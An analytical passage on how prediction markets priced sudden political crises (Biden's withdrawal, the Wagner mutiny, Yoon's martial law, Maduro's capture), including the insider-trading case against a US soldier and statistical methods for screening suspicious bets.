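PredictIt limited each trader's stake to $850, so no single account could dominate, which makes it a useful comparison. On the morning of 3 July, its traders gave Biden a 43% chance of the nomination, according to MUFG's *Betting Markets Rapidly Repricing Biden Probabilities* (2024). Polymarket's 42% chance of a withdrawal before the convention implied that he had up to a 58% chance of winning the nomination. A large bettor could have caused that gap, as could a few hours' difference on a day when prices were moving fast. By 5 July Polymarket's nomination price was 42%, so any support from AnonBidenBull had not kept it high.

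A mistaken bettor also gives better-informed traders a reason to trade. On 17 July, anyone who doubted the 80% nomination price could buy No for about 20 cents and collect a dollar if Biden left. AnonBidenBull's losses went to the traders who bet against the account. Such trades correct the price only if enough informed traders have cash available. Silver, who became an adviser to Polymarket that month, wrote in a book quoted by Axios that big elections attract "so much dumb money" that informed traders may not be able to offset it. Nothing about AnonBidenBull's losses suggests deliberate manipulation.

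### Was it a success for prediction markets?

Tapscott argues that the markets anticipated Biden's withdrawal weeks in advance, while most pundits thought it nearly impossible. In his account, the price reached 70% two weeks before the public learned that Pelosi and other prominent Democrats were privately urging Biden to go. Axios reports that traders still gave a 66% chance of withdrawal on the day Biden said "as clearly as I can" that he was staying.

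This is partly right. Traders took the possibility seriously before the debate, raised their estimate quickly after it, and never again treated a withdrawal as a remote risk. No poll could have answered the question. But both articles pick out favorable moments. Biden's denials did persuade many traders, since the price fell from nearly 80% to about 30% in the week after 3 July. On 16 July, five days before he left, it was still only about 33%. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from a constant 50% forecast.

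Some people wondered whether the prices had contributed to the withdrawal. Donors and politicians could have abandoned Biden because they saw a 70% chance that he would leave, making the forecast partly self-fulfilling. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, considers this plausible but finds no way to separate the effect of prices from that of polls, news coverage and the debate itself. The reporting on Pelosi's private argument points to polls, since CNN, as quoted by The Block, reported that she told Biden polling showed he could not win.

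The strongest objection to calling this a success is that slow, public crises are the easiest to track. Biden's decision depended partly on his party's continued support, and politicians kept telling reporters where they stood. Traders had more than three weeks to revise their estimates. Altman and Huang lost their jobs through private decisions by a few directors, which gave traders much less to observe. Fan and colleagues found a similar difference between scheduled and sudden events on Polymarket. One day ahead, prices were on the right side of 50% for all 51 central-bank decisions but for only 56% of unscheduled geopolitical events.

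Biden also made his final decision in private. By Friday 19 July, traders knew that much of his party wanted him to leave the race, but not what he would decide over the weekend. The price fell that day, two days before he withdrew.

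## Mutiny and martial law: Russia in June 2023 and South Korea in December 2024

Traders get no public run-up to a mutiny or a declaration of martial law, whereas Democrats argued in public for more than three weeks before Joe Biden withdrew. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenaries marched on Moscow and turned back within about a day, before many people had placed a bet. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and lifted it about six hours later. That crisis continued for four months, through two votes in parliament and a court ruling, and traders bet tens of millions of dollars on it.

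### Russia before the march

Prigozhin led the Wagner Group, a private army that had been fighting for Russia in Ukraine. On 23 June he turned it against Russia's military leaders, demanding the handover of the defense minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov. His men captured the city of Rostov-on-Don and drove north. They shot down six helicopters and a plane, killing at least thirteen people, but met almost no resistance on the ground, according to Crisis Group (2023).

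The quarrel behind the mutiny was public. Two weeks before it, Jayce (2023) asked users of the forecasting site Good Judgment Open when Prigozhin would stop leading Wagner or flee (*When will Yevgeny Prigozhin either cease to be the leader*). Russia Matters' *Russia in Review, June 23-30, 2023* (2023) reports that US intelligence officials described Wagner's preparations to senior colleagues on 21 June. The agencies kept silent because they feared that Putin would accuse them of orchestrating a coup.

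Even an official willing to break the law would have found little to bet on. Polymarket had two contracts on whether Putin would remain president, one through June and one through December. From opening to close, the first had $123,000 in trading by 100 people and the second $592,000 by 360, according to Struct. Neither was about a mutiny, and an official who knew that Wagner would move against Shoigu still would not have known whether Putin would fall. A plotter could have bought No and hoped to sell it during the panic, but the winnings would have been tiny compared with the risk of prison or death.

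### The day of the march

New questions appeared after the march began. Polymarket's contract on whether Putin would still be president at the end of Monday 26 June drew 137 traders and $138,000. The final trades that Struct lists were at 99 cents, so by the end traders were almost certain he would remain president. Those trades don't show how far the price had fallen on Saturday.

The 219 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the Wagner Group control a part of Moscow* (2023), which also opened that Saturday, ended at 0.1% and scored 96.6 out of a possible 100. That score is an average over a week, and the danger lasted only hours, so it is weak evidence that they judged the danger calmly at the time. A community that said 40% for the first eight hours and almost zero afterwards would have scored about the same.

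The Swift Centre, a group of experienced forecasters, published its estimates as the news came in. Its main question was whether the revolt would have succeeded or still be under way after two weeks. In Swift Centre's *Live forecasting* (2023), one forecaster went up to 75% after Putin called the mutiny treason, because a quick compromise looked unlikely. Another stayed at 27%, arguing that the information was so conflicting that it was best to rely on how often coups succeed. By the afternoon, a third expected Wagner to hold most of Moscow early the next week. The group's combined forecast peaked at 58%, according to Swift Centre's *The outlook after the mutiny*, and Prigozhin called off the advance that evening.

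The 58% included outcomes in which Putin stayed in power. Early that morning, one forecaster had given a 30% chance that the government would crush the revolt within two weeks, 35% that defections would topple it, and 35% that the fighting would drag on. The group's question combined the last two outcomes, which add up to 70%, twice the chance of a quick overthrow. Prigozhin could also have "succeeded" by getting rid of Shoigu and Gerasimov while Putin stayed.

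### Was 58% an overreaction?

The forecast was probably somewhat high. On the first night, the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, had already judged the rebellion "unlikely to succeed" in its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 23, 2023* (2023). Some of the Swift forecasters later felt they had gone too high, particularly once it was clear that Russia's leadership had not been isolated. Most still thought that what they knew had justified the forecast.

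Prigozhin's retreat is only weak evidence for the lower figure. The revolt had a 42% chance of collapsing if its true chance of success was 58%, and a 72% chance if it was 28%, one of the group's estimates of how often coups succeed. The collapse was therefore about 1.7 times as likely under the lower figure. Someone who had thought the two figures equally plausible should now be 63% confident in the lower one.

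Moving from 28% to 58% requires evidence about 3.6 times as likely in a revolt that lasts or succeeds as in one that collapses. An almost unopposed march by thousands of soldiers could plausibly be evidence that strong. Part of the gap also needs no evidence, since the question counted a revolt that was still going, even if it had not succeeded.

Experts disagreed about Putin's position even after the retreat. Chatham House's *Putin has limited options after the Prigozhin mutiny* (2023) argued two days later that the mutiny had dramatically weakened his authority. In October, the Warsaw research institute OSW (2023) concluded that the mutiny had not undermined his place in the system, although the regime had temporarily lost its stability. Polling supports OSW's view, if Russians answered honestly. *How has the war in Ukraine affected Russian sentiments?* (2024) compared 893 interviews from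 the month before the mutiny with 1,124 from the weeks after it and found no significant change in support for Putin.

About a month after the mutiny, Swift's forecasters gave Putin a 91% chance of finishing the year as president. They put the chance of another revolt at 10%, and Putin's chance of still being president at the end of the year if one happened at 58%. A new revolt therefore accounted for about four of the nine points of risk. The other five points, for Putin leaving office without another revolt, seem high for a five-month period. On Good Judgment Open's *Will Vladimir Putin cease to be the president of the Russian Federation* (2022), the crowd's forecast ended at about 3%, and even that was high for a question about to close. Swift's forecasters were too confident that Prigozhin would survive, however, giving him an 83% chance of living to the end of the year. He died in a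 plane crash on 23 August.

### Martial law in South Korea

Yoon declared martial law at 10:23 p.m. on 3 December 2024. *Yoon's Failed Political Coup and South Korea's Mounting Crisis* (Lee, 2024) describes the public as "shocked and stupefied". Lawmakers met at around 1 a.m. and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. The rules of Polymarket's contract on whether Yoon would lift it that day refer to this vote, so the contract was written afterwards. Struct lists 392 traders and $555,000 for the contract. It could help people judge whether Yoon would obey parliament, but it came too late to forecast the declaration or the vote.

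The table tracks prices on the later contracts. The first price comes from Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon to Step Down Within a Month* (2024) and the second from Benzinga's *South Korea's President To Be Impeached In 2024?* (2024). The prices around the two impeachment votes come from Asia Business Daily's *Overseas Betting Site "President Yoon Impeachment Probability? 14%" Plummets* (2024), Jin's *Polymarket Yoon Impeachment Prediction Surges to 92% After Speech* (2024), and Kim's *95% Chance of Yoon's Impeachment*. The prices for Yoon's removal come from Asia Business Daily's *World's Largest Betting Site*, Bloomingbit's *Will Yoon be impeached... World's largest betting site predicts '80% probability'*, eNCA's *Gamblers bet on South Korean president's fate*, and Jin's *As President Yoon's Verdict Date is Set... Impeachment Probability Soars to 64%*.

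| Date | News | Polymarket price |
|---|---|---|
| 4 December, morning in Seoul | Yoon has lifted martial law | Resigns in 2024: 73% |
| 4 December, US coverage | Pressure on Yoon grows | Impeached in 2024: 37% |
| 7 December, 5 p.m. | The ruling party walks out of the first vote | Impeached in 2024: 14% |
| 12 December, 11:11 a.m. | Yoon says he will fight | Impeached in 2024: 92%; resigns: 13% |
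| 14 December, 2:30 p.m. | The second vote is due | Impeached in 2024: 95% |
| 14 December, later | Parliament impeaches Yoon | Out before April: about 80% |
| Late December | The case is before the Constitutional Court | Out before April: 47% |
| February 2025 | The case continues | Out before April: 75% |
| March | The court has still not ruled | Out before April: 68% |
| 1 April | The court sets its ruling for 4 April | Out before May: 64% |

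The worst forecast was the earliest one, that Yoon would probably resign within the month, which he never did. Traders had bet about $391,000 on that contract within hours of the declaration of martial law. By 12 December, when bets totalled about $4 million, its price had fallen to 13%.

The 14% price on 7 December also looks like a mistake. Traders seem to have treated one failed vote as almost final. Impeachment needed 200 votes, and the opposition held 192 seats. Three members of the ruling party took part despite the boycott, so the motion was five votes short, according to DW (2024). The opposition still had more than three weeks of the year to try again, and promised to do so as early as the following Wednesday.

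A rough test for this kind of overreaction is to add up the squared price changes through settlement. If a price is unbiased at every moment, earlier changes don't predict later ones, and the sum should average p(1 − p), where p is the starting price. For a starting price of 37%, that average is 0.23. The reported prices went from 37% to 14%, 92%, 89% and 95% before the contract settled at 100%, and the squared changes add up to 0.67, nearly three times the average. A single contract can exceed the average by chance, and even a direct jump from 37% to 100% would have given 0.40, so the test is informative only over many contracts.

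Contract terms could be unclear even when a vote was scheduled. Another contract, with 1,731 traders and $4 million in trading on Struct, paid Yes if fewer than 180 members backed impeachment in the first vote. Turnout fell short of the required level, so officials dropped the motion without counting the ballots, a case the contract's rule did not cover.

### Waiting for the court

Impeachment only suspended Yoon, and at least six of the Constitutional Court's eight justices had to vote to remove him. Polymarket's contract on whether he would be out before April drew 14,327 traders and $36 million, according to Struct. It was a poor measure of whether the court would remove him, because Yes would pay nothing if he lost office in April.

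PISM's *Short-Lived Martial Law Deepens South Korea's Political Crisis* (2024) predicted a ruling within six months of the impeachment. If the ruling was equally likely to come on any day in that period, there was a 59% chance of it coming by 31 March, so a price of 80% for removal by that date was too high even if removal was certain. But traders had reason to expect a faster decision, because the court had decided every earlier presidential impeachment in less time than it eventually took over Yoon's.

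In March eNCA explained the 68% price as though a No bet would win only if the court threw out the impeachment. Accrue's *Yoon out as president of South Korea before April?* shows that No also won if the court had not ruled by the deadline of 31 March. The court removed Yoon on 4 April by eight votes to none, as GZERO Media's *South Korean leader to learn his political fate on Friday* (2025) reports. Traders who had correctly bet on his removal lost their whole stake because the ruling came four days after the deadline. Poor timing is a common weakness, since Fan and colleagues estimate that only about an eighth of the information in Polymarket's prices concerns when events happen.

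A second contract, with a deadline of 30 April, drew $54 million from 3,640 traders. Once the court had set a date, timing hardly mattered, so the 64% price was almost entirely a forecast of the verdict. It correctly favoured removal but still implied a 36% chance that Yoon would return to power. The justices deliberated in private, and traders knew little more about their views than traders in the OpenAI markets had known about the directors' views.

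Most traders apparently expected the justices to vote together more than they would if each decided independently, and the justices did. If the votes had been independent, a 64% chance of at least six for removal would mean that each justice had about a 73.5% chance of voting that way, and that there was a 53% chance of exactly five or six such votes. But the contract covering those two results fell only 16.4 points to zero in its last day of trading, according to Orrery's *Will 5-6 justices on South Korea's Constitutional Court vote for Yoon's impeachment*.

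### Why the first hours are hardest

Early reports are often wrong or impossible to check. Prigozhin justified his mutiny with a video of what he called a missile strike on a Wagner camp. The Institute for the Study of War could not verify the video and thought it might be fabricated. After the retreat, a Swift forecaster expected Wagner to achieve its main goals because Russian state media were apparently reporting changes in the military leadership, but Shoigu and Gerasimov kept their jobs. Traders who wait for confirmation lose the chance to profit, so prices can move on claims that few traders would defend the next day.

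Even a contract opened in advance may not cover the crisis that occurs. Struct lists a Polymarket contract on a coup attempt in Russia during the last five months of 2025, with $128,000 in trading. It required an attempt by "military, security forces, or other state actors" to overthrow or seize control of the government or its leadership. The Wagner mutiny might not have qualified, since Wagner was nominally private and Prigozhin said he was marching against the generals. Under similar terms, it would have been unclear whether Yoon's declaration of martial law counted, because he already led the government.

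Rarity also makes the price hard to interpret. South Korea had gone more than 40 years without martial law. Someone who knew only that might have put the chance at about 2% a year, or roughly 1 in 2,600 for any one week. As with the contract on Christ's return, a price a few cents too high could persist because correcting it would tie up money for a year. A reader who saw a price of 4 cents could not tell whether the risk had doubled or traders had better uses for their money than correcting the price.

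### What coup statistics add

Statistical forecasts of coups start from past frequencies and adjust for conditions such as a country's wealth, its form of government and whether it has had a recent coup. The probabilities are usually very low. If there are five coup attempts a year among 190 countries, the average country has a 2.6% chance of one in a year and about 0.2% in a month. Even a country at five times the average risk has about a 1% chance in any month.

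Giving every country a 2.6% chance of a coup attempt each year would produce an excellent Brier score of about 0.025, because coup attempts are rare. A model's value depends on whether attempts cluster in the countries it ranks highest. A wealthy democracy such as South Korea would rank near the bottom, so the model would have given no more warning of Yoon's declaration than the markets did.

Base rates are more useful after an attempt has begun, when they can keep a forecaster from overreacting to alarming reports, but it is hard to choose one. A Swift forecaster reviewed ten years of coups listed on Wikipedia and found that 26% had succeeded, or 28% excluding a few doubtful cases. Others in the group started from 50%, citing academic research. The rate depends on the period and on how many hopeless plots the list includes. None of these figures covers removal by foreign forces, as in Venezuela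 in January 2026.

Even the correct success rate is a weak forecast by itself. If 28% of attempts succeed, someone who always says 28% gets an average Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. To do much better, forecasters have to judge which units will defect and whether the leader still controls the capital. Almost nobody outside the fighting knows either of these things in the first hours.

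## Venezuela, January 2026: the capture of Nicolás Maduro and trading on secrets

Before dawn on Saturday 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and took him to New York to face drug trafficking charges. Traders had hardly any suitable contracts for the mutiny in Russia or martial law in South Korea, but they had been betting on Venezuela for weeks. They had put $56.6 million into at least six contracts on Maduro's departure, according to Newser's *Prediction Traders Rapidly Wagered on Maduro's Ouster* (2026). Prosecutors allege that one of the traders was a soldier who had helped plan the raid. If they are right, the case offers a rare measurement of how far a price moves when a buyer knows the secret.

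### The price before the raid

Polymarket's main contract paid out if Maduro was removed from power "for any length of time" between 11 December and 31 January. Detention counted as removal, so the capture alone met the condition. Struct lists 3,951 traders and $15 million in trading. Shortly before the raid, Polymarket's price implied a chance of removal as low as 5.5%, while Kalshi's traders gave a 7% chance that he would leave office before February, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *One Polymarket user made more than $400,000 in profits*. Assuming the same risk on each of the 29 days left, 5.5% is about a 1 in 500 chance per day.

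Traders had put the odds much higher two weeks earlier. The price briefly reached 24.5% on 17 December, the day after Donald Trump ordered a blockade on sanctioned oil tankers linked to Venezuela. If the daily risk had stayed at that level, the passage of time alone would have lowered the price to about 17% by 2 January. It fell to 5.5%, so traders had cut their estimate of the daily risk by roughly two-thirds.

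Traders were growing calmer as the raid came closer. US officials told NBC News that Trump had decided before Christmas to authorize the operation but kept the timing open, according to Wealth Professional's *A trader's US$410,000 Maduro bet win*. The traders' calm was still understandable, because earlier contracts on Maduro leaving by the end of November or December had attracted about $40 million, and everyone who held Yes to the end lost.

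The table shows how the price changed through the night. The prices come from Newser's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. The times of the last bet, the order and the explosions come from Wealth Professional.

| Eastern time | News and events | Chance that Maduro is out by 31 January |
|---|---|---|
| Week to 2 January | The account at the center of the criminal case makes its first bets | 5% to 6% |
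| Friday, just before 10 p.m. | The same account makes its last bet, at 9:58 | 8.5% |
| Saturday, just before 1 a.m. | Trump has secretly ordered the operation (10:46 p.m.); the US has told American airliners to leave Venezuelan airspace (around midnight) | 12.5% |
| 1:45 a.m. | Explosions have been shaking Caracas since about 1 a.m. | About 50% |
| Shortly after 2 a.m. | No announcement about Maduro | About 67% |
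| 4:10 a.m. | Still no announcement | 36.5% |
| About 4:20 a.m. | Trump announces the capture | 95.5% |

The fall to 36.5% came after US forces had attacked. Traders knew about the explosions but not about the capture, and bets on Maduro's removal would have paid nothing if the air raid had left him in office. Each hour without an announcement made that look more likely.

### Whether an observer could have read a warning

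Axios' *Someone made a huge profit predicting Maduro's capture* (2026) says traders appeared to anticipate the capture late on Friday. The price did rise, but not by much. If the whole rise from 5.5% to 8.5% reflected fear of an operation that night, the implied chance of one was 1 − (1 − 0.085)/(1 − 0.055), or about 3%. The same calculation for a price of 12.5% gives about 7%.

A rise this small would also have been hard to tell from a false alarm. Anyone who treated 8.5% or even 12.5% as a sign of imminent danger would have raised the alarm in mid-December too, when the price was twice as high and nothing followed. By the time the price reached 12.5%, the order to airliners was public and was a better clue. The price began to climb steeply at around 1:15 a.m., after the first explosions.

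The record of individual trades contained more information than the price. An account called Burdensome-Mix, opened about a week earlier, had become the largest holder of Yes shares well before news of the raid was public, according to *An anonymous Polymarket trader made $400,000 betting on Maduro's downfall* (Schwartz, 2026). Tyson Brody, a political researcher who watches for unusual trades, noticed the account only after the capture.

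It is unclear what he could have concluded on Friday night. If a purchase like this is 20 times as likely on the eve of an operation as on any other night, an observer who had put the chance of an operation at 1 in 500 should have raised it to about 4%, which means 24 out of 25 such alarms would be false. Someone who already thought the chance was 10%, perhaps because of the order to airliners, should have raised it to nearly 70%. Suspicious trades are therefore most useful to people who have other reasons to worry, provided the trader isn't reacting to the same news.

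### The case against Gannon Van Dyke

On 23 April 2026 prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a 38-year-old Special Forces master sergeant based at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. They allege that he was Burdensome-Mix. He has pleaded not guilty.

According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, the soldier was involved in planning and carrying out the raid from around 8 December and had signed agreements never to disclose classified or sensitive information about military operations. He allegedly opened the Polymarket account on 26 December. ABC News's *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026) reports that the indictment lists 13 purchases of Yes shares between 27 December and 2 January, which cost $33,934 and made a profit of $409,881. The Justice Department's press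 release gives the stake as $33,034 and says the betting continued until 26 January, but the later date must be a mistake because the raid was over by then.

Nearly all the profit came from one contract, on whether Maduro would be removed by the end of January. The CFTC's parallel civil complaint alleges that Van Dyke bought more than 436,000 shares in it and made over $404,000, according to Investment Executive's *CFTC alleges insider trading on prediction market*. That implies an average price of about 7.5 cents per share. His other bets were on US forces entering Venezuela, Trump invoking war powers, and an invasion. Traders later disputed what counted as an invasion.

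Early coverage made the timing look even more dramatic. Michigan Public's *A $400,000 profit on Maduro's capture raises insider trading questions on Polymarket* (2026) describes a $32,000 wager made hours before Trump gave the order. But the Associated Press, as cited by Wealth Professional, found that more than half the money was bet on the last evening and the rest over the preceding week. An insider who knew about the plan but not the date might well bet this way, but so might an outsider who became more convinced as the week went on.

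To support their case, prosecutors also allege that Van Dyke withdrew most of the winnings on the day of the raid and sent most of his proceeds through a foreign cryptocurrency vault to a new brokerage account. On 6 January, after reports about the trades had spread, he allegedly asked Polymarket to delete his account and falsely claimed to have lost access to its email address. Meister, Griswold and colleagues (2026) add in *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* that he allegedly reached the offshore exchange through a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location.

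If he tried to hide, he did it badly. In January a spokesperson for Chainalysis, which analyzes blockchain records, told NBC News that the bettor had cashed out through a major American exchange and that investigators would have little trouble finding the person. Polymarket says it identified the trader and referred the matter to the Justice Department, and it called the arrest "proof the system works", according to Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid*. The arrest may deter others, but it came more than three months after the payout.

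### What the jury has to decide

No US authority had brought an insider trading case over a prediction market before. The charges include the first use of the "Eddie Murphy rule", a 2010 law. It is named after the star of *Trading Places*, in which commodity traders try to profit from a stolen government crop report. The rule bars federal employees from trading futures, options or swaps on non-public information they obtained through their work. It also covers anyone who steals or misappropriates such information from the government and uses it to enter into a swap.

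Van Dyke also faces a broader charge of commodities fraud, for allegedly misusing information in breach of a duty to its source. These three counts each carry up to ten years in prison. Wire fraud carries up to 20 years, and a count of moving the proceeds up to ten.

In the summer, his lawyers asked the judge to throw out the case, arguing that the alleged bets aren't a crime (Van Voris, 2026). Their main argument was that a bet on Maduro is not a swap. At a hearing in October, Daniela Manzi called it "gambling, not hedging" and argued that the law requires a direct connection to an economic outcome. Judge Margaret Garnett asked her to consider Venezuela's oil wealth (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). Garnett also said that "the swap is just part of it" and that the core of the accusation was a government official's use of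 classified information.

Garnett refused to dismiss the charges and left the question of swaps for the trial. The answer could determine three of the five counts, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026). The defense has not conceded that Van Dyke made the trades, but it has also suggested that they could have been based on public information. That is possible in principle, since the US had been blockading Venezuela for weeks, and Axios' *$30,000 Maduro bet sparks debate over insider trading in prediction markets* notes that news of the planned raid had leaked to several media outlets. Prosecutors have to prove that Van Dyke used secret information, but a jury may find the defense's suggestion harder to believe about someone who helped plan the raid.

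His lawyers also wanted to argue that he had kept his promise not to disclose anything, but Garnett ruled that they cannot present this to the jury as a defense to insider trading. ABC News reported in *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026) that they also challenged the trial's location a week before it began, saying that prosecutors had no evidence connecting the alleged crimes to New York. Jury selection began on Monday 7 December 2026, so the allegations remain unproved.

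### The contracts on Saddam Hussein

Traders had bet before on US forces removing the leader of an oil-rich country. In *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?* (2003), Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz studied contracts on the exchange TradeSports that paid out if Saddam Hussein was out of office by a given date. The US military build-up was public, and the price moved with news about diplomacy and troops. It also stayed fairly close to the daily estimates of the chance of war that journalist William Saletan published in *Slate*.

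The economists used the contracts to estimate the cost of a war rather than to warn of one. They compared changes in the contract's price with changes in oil and share prices over the same period. When the implied probability of war rose by ten percentage points, oil rose by about $1 a barrel. Scaling this up suggests that going from no chance of war to certain war would raise the price of oil by about $10 a barrel in the short run. The same method implied that war would lower the value of US shares by around 15%.

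Those estimates depend on the contract price and the other markets reacting to the same news about war, rather than to something else that happened that day. They still give a reason to ask Garnett's question about oil. If investors in 2003 thought Hussein's removal would affect the price of oil, a contract on Maduro's removal could plausibly have an economic consequence too, even if the buyer only wanted to gamble.

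### Screening accounts for suspicious bets

Researchers looking for informed trades on Polymarket start with the public record of every account's purchases. The law professors Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir (2026) screened more than 93,000 markets, treating each account's position in each market as one case. According to *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026), they combined five features into a score: the bet's size relative to other people's bets, its size relative to the same trader's other bets, its profitability, how soon before the event the trader made it, and how consistently the trader bet on one side.

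The account Burdensome-Mix fits most of this description. It bet only on Yes, put in more than half the money in the last few hours, and made 12 times its stake. Comparing these bets with the trader's other bets is less helpful, because the account was new and had no history.

Mitts and Ofir flagged 210,718 cases with total profits of about $143 million over two years. That is an average of about $680 each, so most must have been far smaller than the Maduro trade. The flagged bets won 69.9% of the time, more than 60 standard deviations above what random shuffling of the data produced.

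The win rate is high partly because profitability was one of the criteria for flagging a bet. The comparison with shuffled data corrects for this only if the shuffled bets are selected in the same way. The win rate also means little without the purchase prices, since someone who buys shares at 70 cents should win about 70% of the time without inside information. Even if luck cannot explain the profits, the traders may have been good forecasters rather than insiders.

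### Testing for luck

Gómez-Cram and colleagues (2026) tested whole accounts instead of single positions. They used Polymarket's complete history, which covers 1.72 million accounts, 210,322 markets and $13.76 billion in trading. In their method, sign randomization, an account's trades stay the same except that a coin toss decides whether each was a bet for or against the event. Repeating this many times shows how much the account might have made by luck. If its real profit is higher than almost all the simulated ones, luck is a poor explanation.

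*Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports that 3.14% of accounts, or about 54,000, were responsible for most price discovery, the process by which new information gets into the price. It also reports that 1,950 accounts, about one in 880, were identified as candidates for trading on non-public information. Many of the 54,000 accounts presumably belong to people who read the news more carefully than others. The 1,950 are accounts to investigate, and some of their owners may be innocent.

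The threshold for flagging accounts matters because there are so many of them. A test with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 17,000 of the 1.72 million accounts as skilled even if nobody had any special knowledge.

Tests of this kind work best for people who bet on many separate questions. In December 2025, one Polymarket trader won 22 of 23 bets on Google's list of the year's most popular searches, according to Axios. If those had been independent bets at even odds, the chance of winning at least 22 would have been about 1 in 350,000. The record is striking, although the real chance was higher because places on one list depend on each other and some of the bets may have been on favorites.

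The Maduro trades are a much harder case. Nearly all 13 of Van Dyke's alleged bets depended on a single raid, so they won together and would have lost together. Thirteen coin tosses would match his results only once in 8,192 attempts, but that figure overstates the evidence against luck because the bets were not independent. Statistically, they are closer to one lucky guess at long odds than to 13 correct forecasts. The important evidence in the case is Van Dyke's job and his alleged efforts to avoid detection, neither of which appears in the trading data.

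### Measuring how much leaked

Nechepurenko's information leakage score applies to a market rather than to an account. It measures how much of the price's journey to its final value took place before the news was public:

leakage score = (price just before the news − opening price)/(outcome − opening price),

where the outcome is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. A score of zero means that the price had not moved towards the outcome before the news, and a score of 1 means that it had moved all the way.

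The Maduro contract's score depends heavily on the dates chosen. The first two calculations here start from a price of 5.5%, although the contract had opened weeks earlier. If the news was the first explosions, the price just before it was 12.5%, and the score is 0.07/0.945, or about 7%. If the news was Trump's announcement, the last reported price was 36.5%, and the score is 33%, but much of the extra rise was a reaction to explosions that people across Caracas could hear. Starting instead from the December peak of 24.5% gives a score of −16% for the explosions, which would suggest that traders had been misled.

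Nechepurenko's rules are meant to exclude such cases. The opening price must be between 10% and 90%, and the score must not change much when the time of the news is moved slightly. He also adjusts the score for the effect of deadlines. Suppose a contract opens at 30% and falls to 10% over several quiet weeks before the event happens. The raw score is −0.2/0.7, or −29%, even if no trader had any false information. If the passage of time alone would have lowered the price to 10%, the adjusted score is zero.

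Of 12,708 Polymarket contracts on military, corporate and regulatory events, Nechepurenko could compute a score for 88, and only 12 of those scores were robust to small changes in the time of the news. In an earlier test on the 2026 US-Iran conflict, he could score only one contract, and its score changed from +11% to −33% depending on how he dated the event. He had calculated that he would need about 14 known insider cases to tell a fairly good detector from a useless one.

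The method did worst on the cases it was designed for. Nechepurenko collected 32 contracts from eight publicly reported episodes of suspected insider trading, and only one, on US approval of Bitcoin funds, was usable. Its score was 1%, so almost nothing had leaked into the price. All 12 Venezuelan contracts dropped out, as did six on Iran, because words such as "strike" and "custody" made it unclear which event should count as the news. (The paper gives 14 as the number of contracts excluded for this reason, which is hard to square with 12 plus six.)

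Dating the news was a problem even for ordinary contracts. Nechepurenko used a language model with web search to date each event, but in a second check of 50 contracts, the exact dates agreed only 57.8% of the time, below the target of at least 90%.

Among the 88 contracts, the typical raw score was negative in every group he examined. Adjusting for deadlines raised it from −21% to −2% for formal regulatory decisions since 2024, so the passage of time explains nearly all of the apparent error in that group. For military and corporate events, the adjustment raised it from −55% to −34%. These figures give no sign that leaks usually push prices towards the truth before the news, but the sample is too small and selective to rule this out.

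The estimates of daily risk in this and earlier crises assume a constant hazard rate, and the study also provides some evidence about that assumption. A constant rate fitted badly when Nechepurenko pooled 57 contracts of different kinds, but it fitted slightly better than the alternative for the 22 contracts on formal regulatory decisions. The assumption may therefore be reasonable within one kind of event, but 22 regulatory decisions are weak evidence for applying it to coups and raids.

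None of these methods would have helped on the night of 2 January. Mitts and Ofir's screen uses profits and the time remaining before settlement, which nobody knows until the event is over. *ForesightFlow* proposes a detector that would run while a market is open, using features such as an account's age and source of funds. Its rate of false alarms will be unknown until somebody tests it on live markets.

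### Whether insider trades make prices better

Some advocates of prediction markets welcome insider trading. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, called the suspected Maduro trade "a feature, not a bug" and "a social good", according to Axios. These advocates argue that a person who knows a secret will buy until the price reflects it, and everyone else can then see the price for free. They say a ban keeps that information out of the price and makes the public forecast worse.

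The best example in favor of trading on secrets also concerns Venezuela. About 12 hours before the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize was announced, traders gave the opposition leader María Corina Machado a 3.5% chance of winning. The price then rose sharply to 73%, as Caracas Chronicles recounts in *Is Polymarket Predicting Trump Will Invoke War Powers?* (2026), and she won. If a leak caused the rise, as many people suspected, it turned a very poor forecast (a Brier score of 0.93) into a good one (0.07).

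The improvement on Maduro was small, even if the alleged insider caused the whole rise from 5.5% to 8.5%, which lowered the Brier score from 0.89 to 0.84. Wolfers and Zitzewitz's formula helps explain why. If the other traders on average put the chance at 5.5% and one trader put it at 90%, that trader would need about 4% of the money in the market to raise the price to 8.5%, and more than half to raise it to 50%. A soldier with $34,000 could not raise it to 50% in a market of this size unless other people noticed and copied the purchases.

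An insider also has good reasons to avoid notice, because a rising price makes further shares more expensive and a conspicuous purchase invites an investigation. *ForesightFlow* reports a similar pattern before the US and Israel struck Iran in February 2026, when the owners of six new accounts bought Yes shares for as little as ten cents in the last hours and made about $1.2 million. If they were insiders, they profited greatly from their information, but people watching the price could learn very little of it.

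A price that reveals a military secret informs the public but also endangers the people involved. In a statement reproduced by Mondo Visione, the CFTC's enforcement director, David Miller, accused Van Dyke of putting the lives and security of service members at risk. The price that night was probably too vague to endanger anybody. But the argument for insider trading depends on prices becoming more informative, and Maduro's guards could have read them as easily as a journalist in New York. The argument is also in some tension with Van Dyke's claim that he disclosed nothing, because if his alleged trades informed the public, they also gave away something about the raid.

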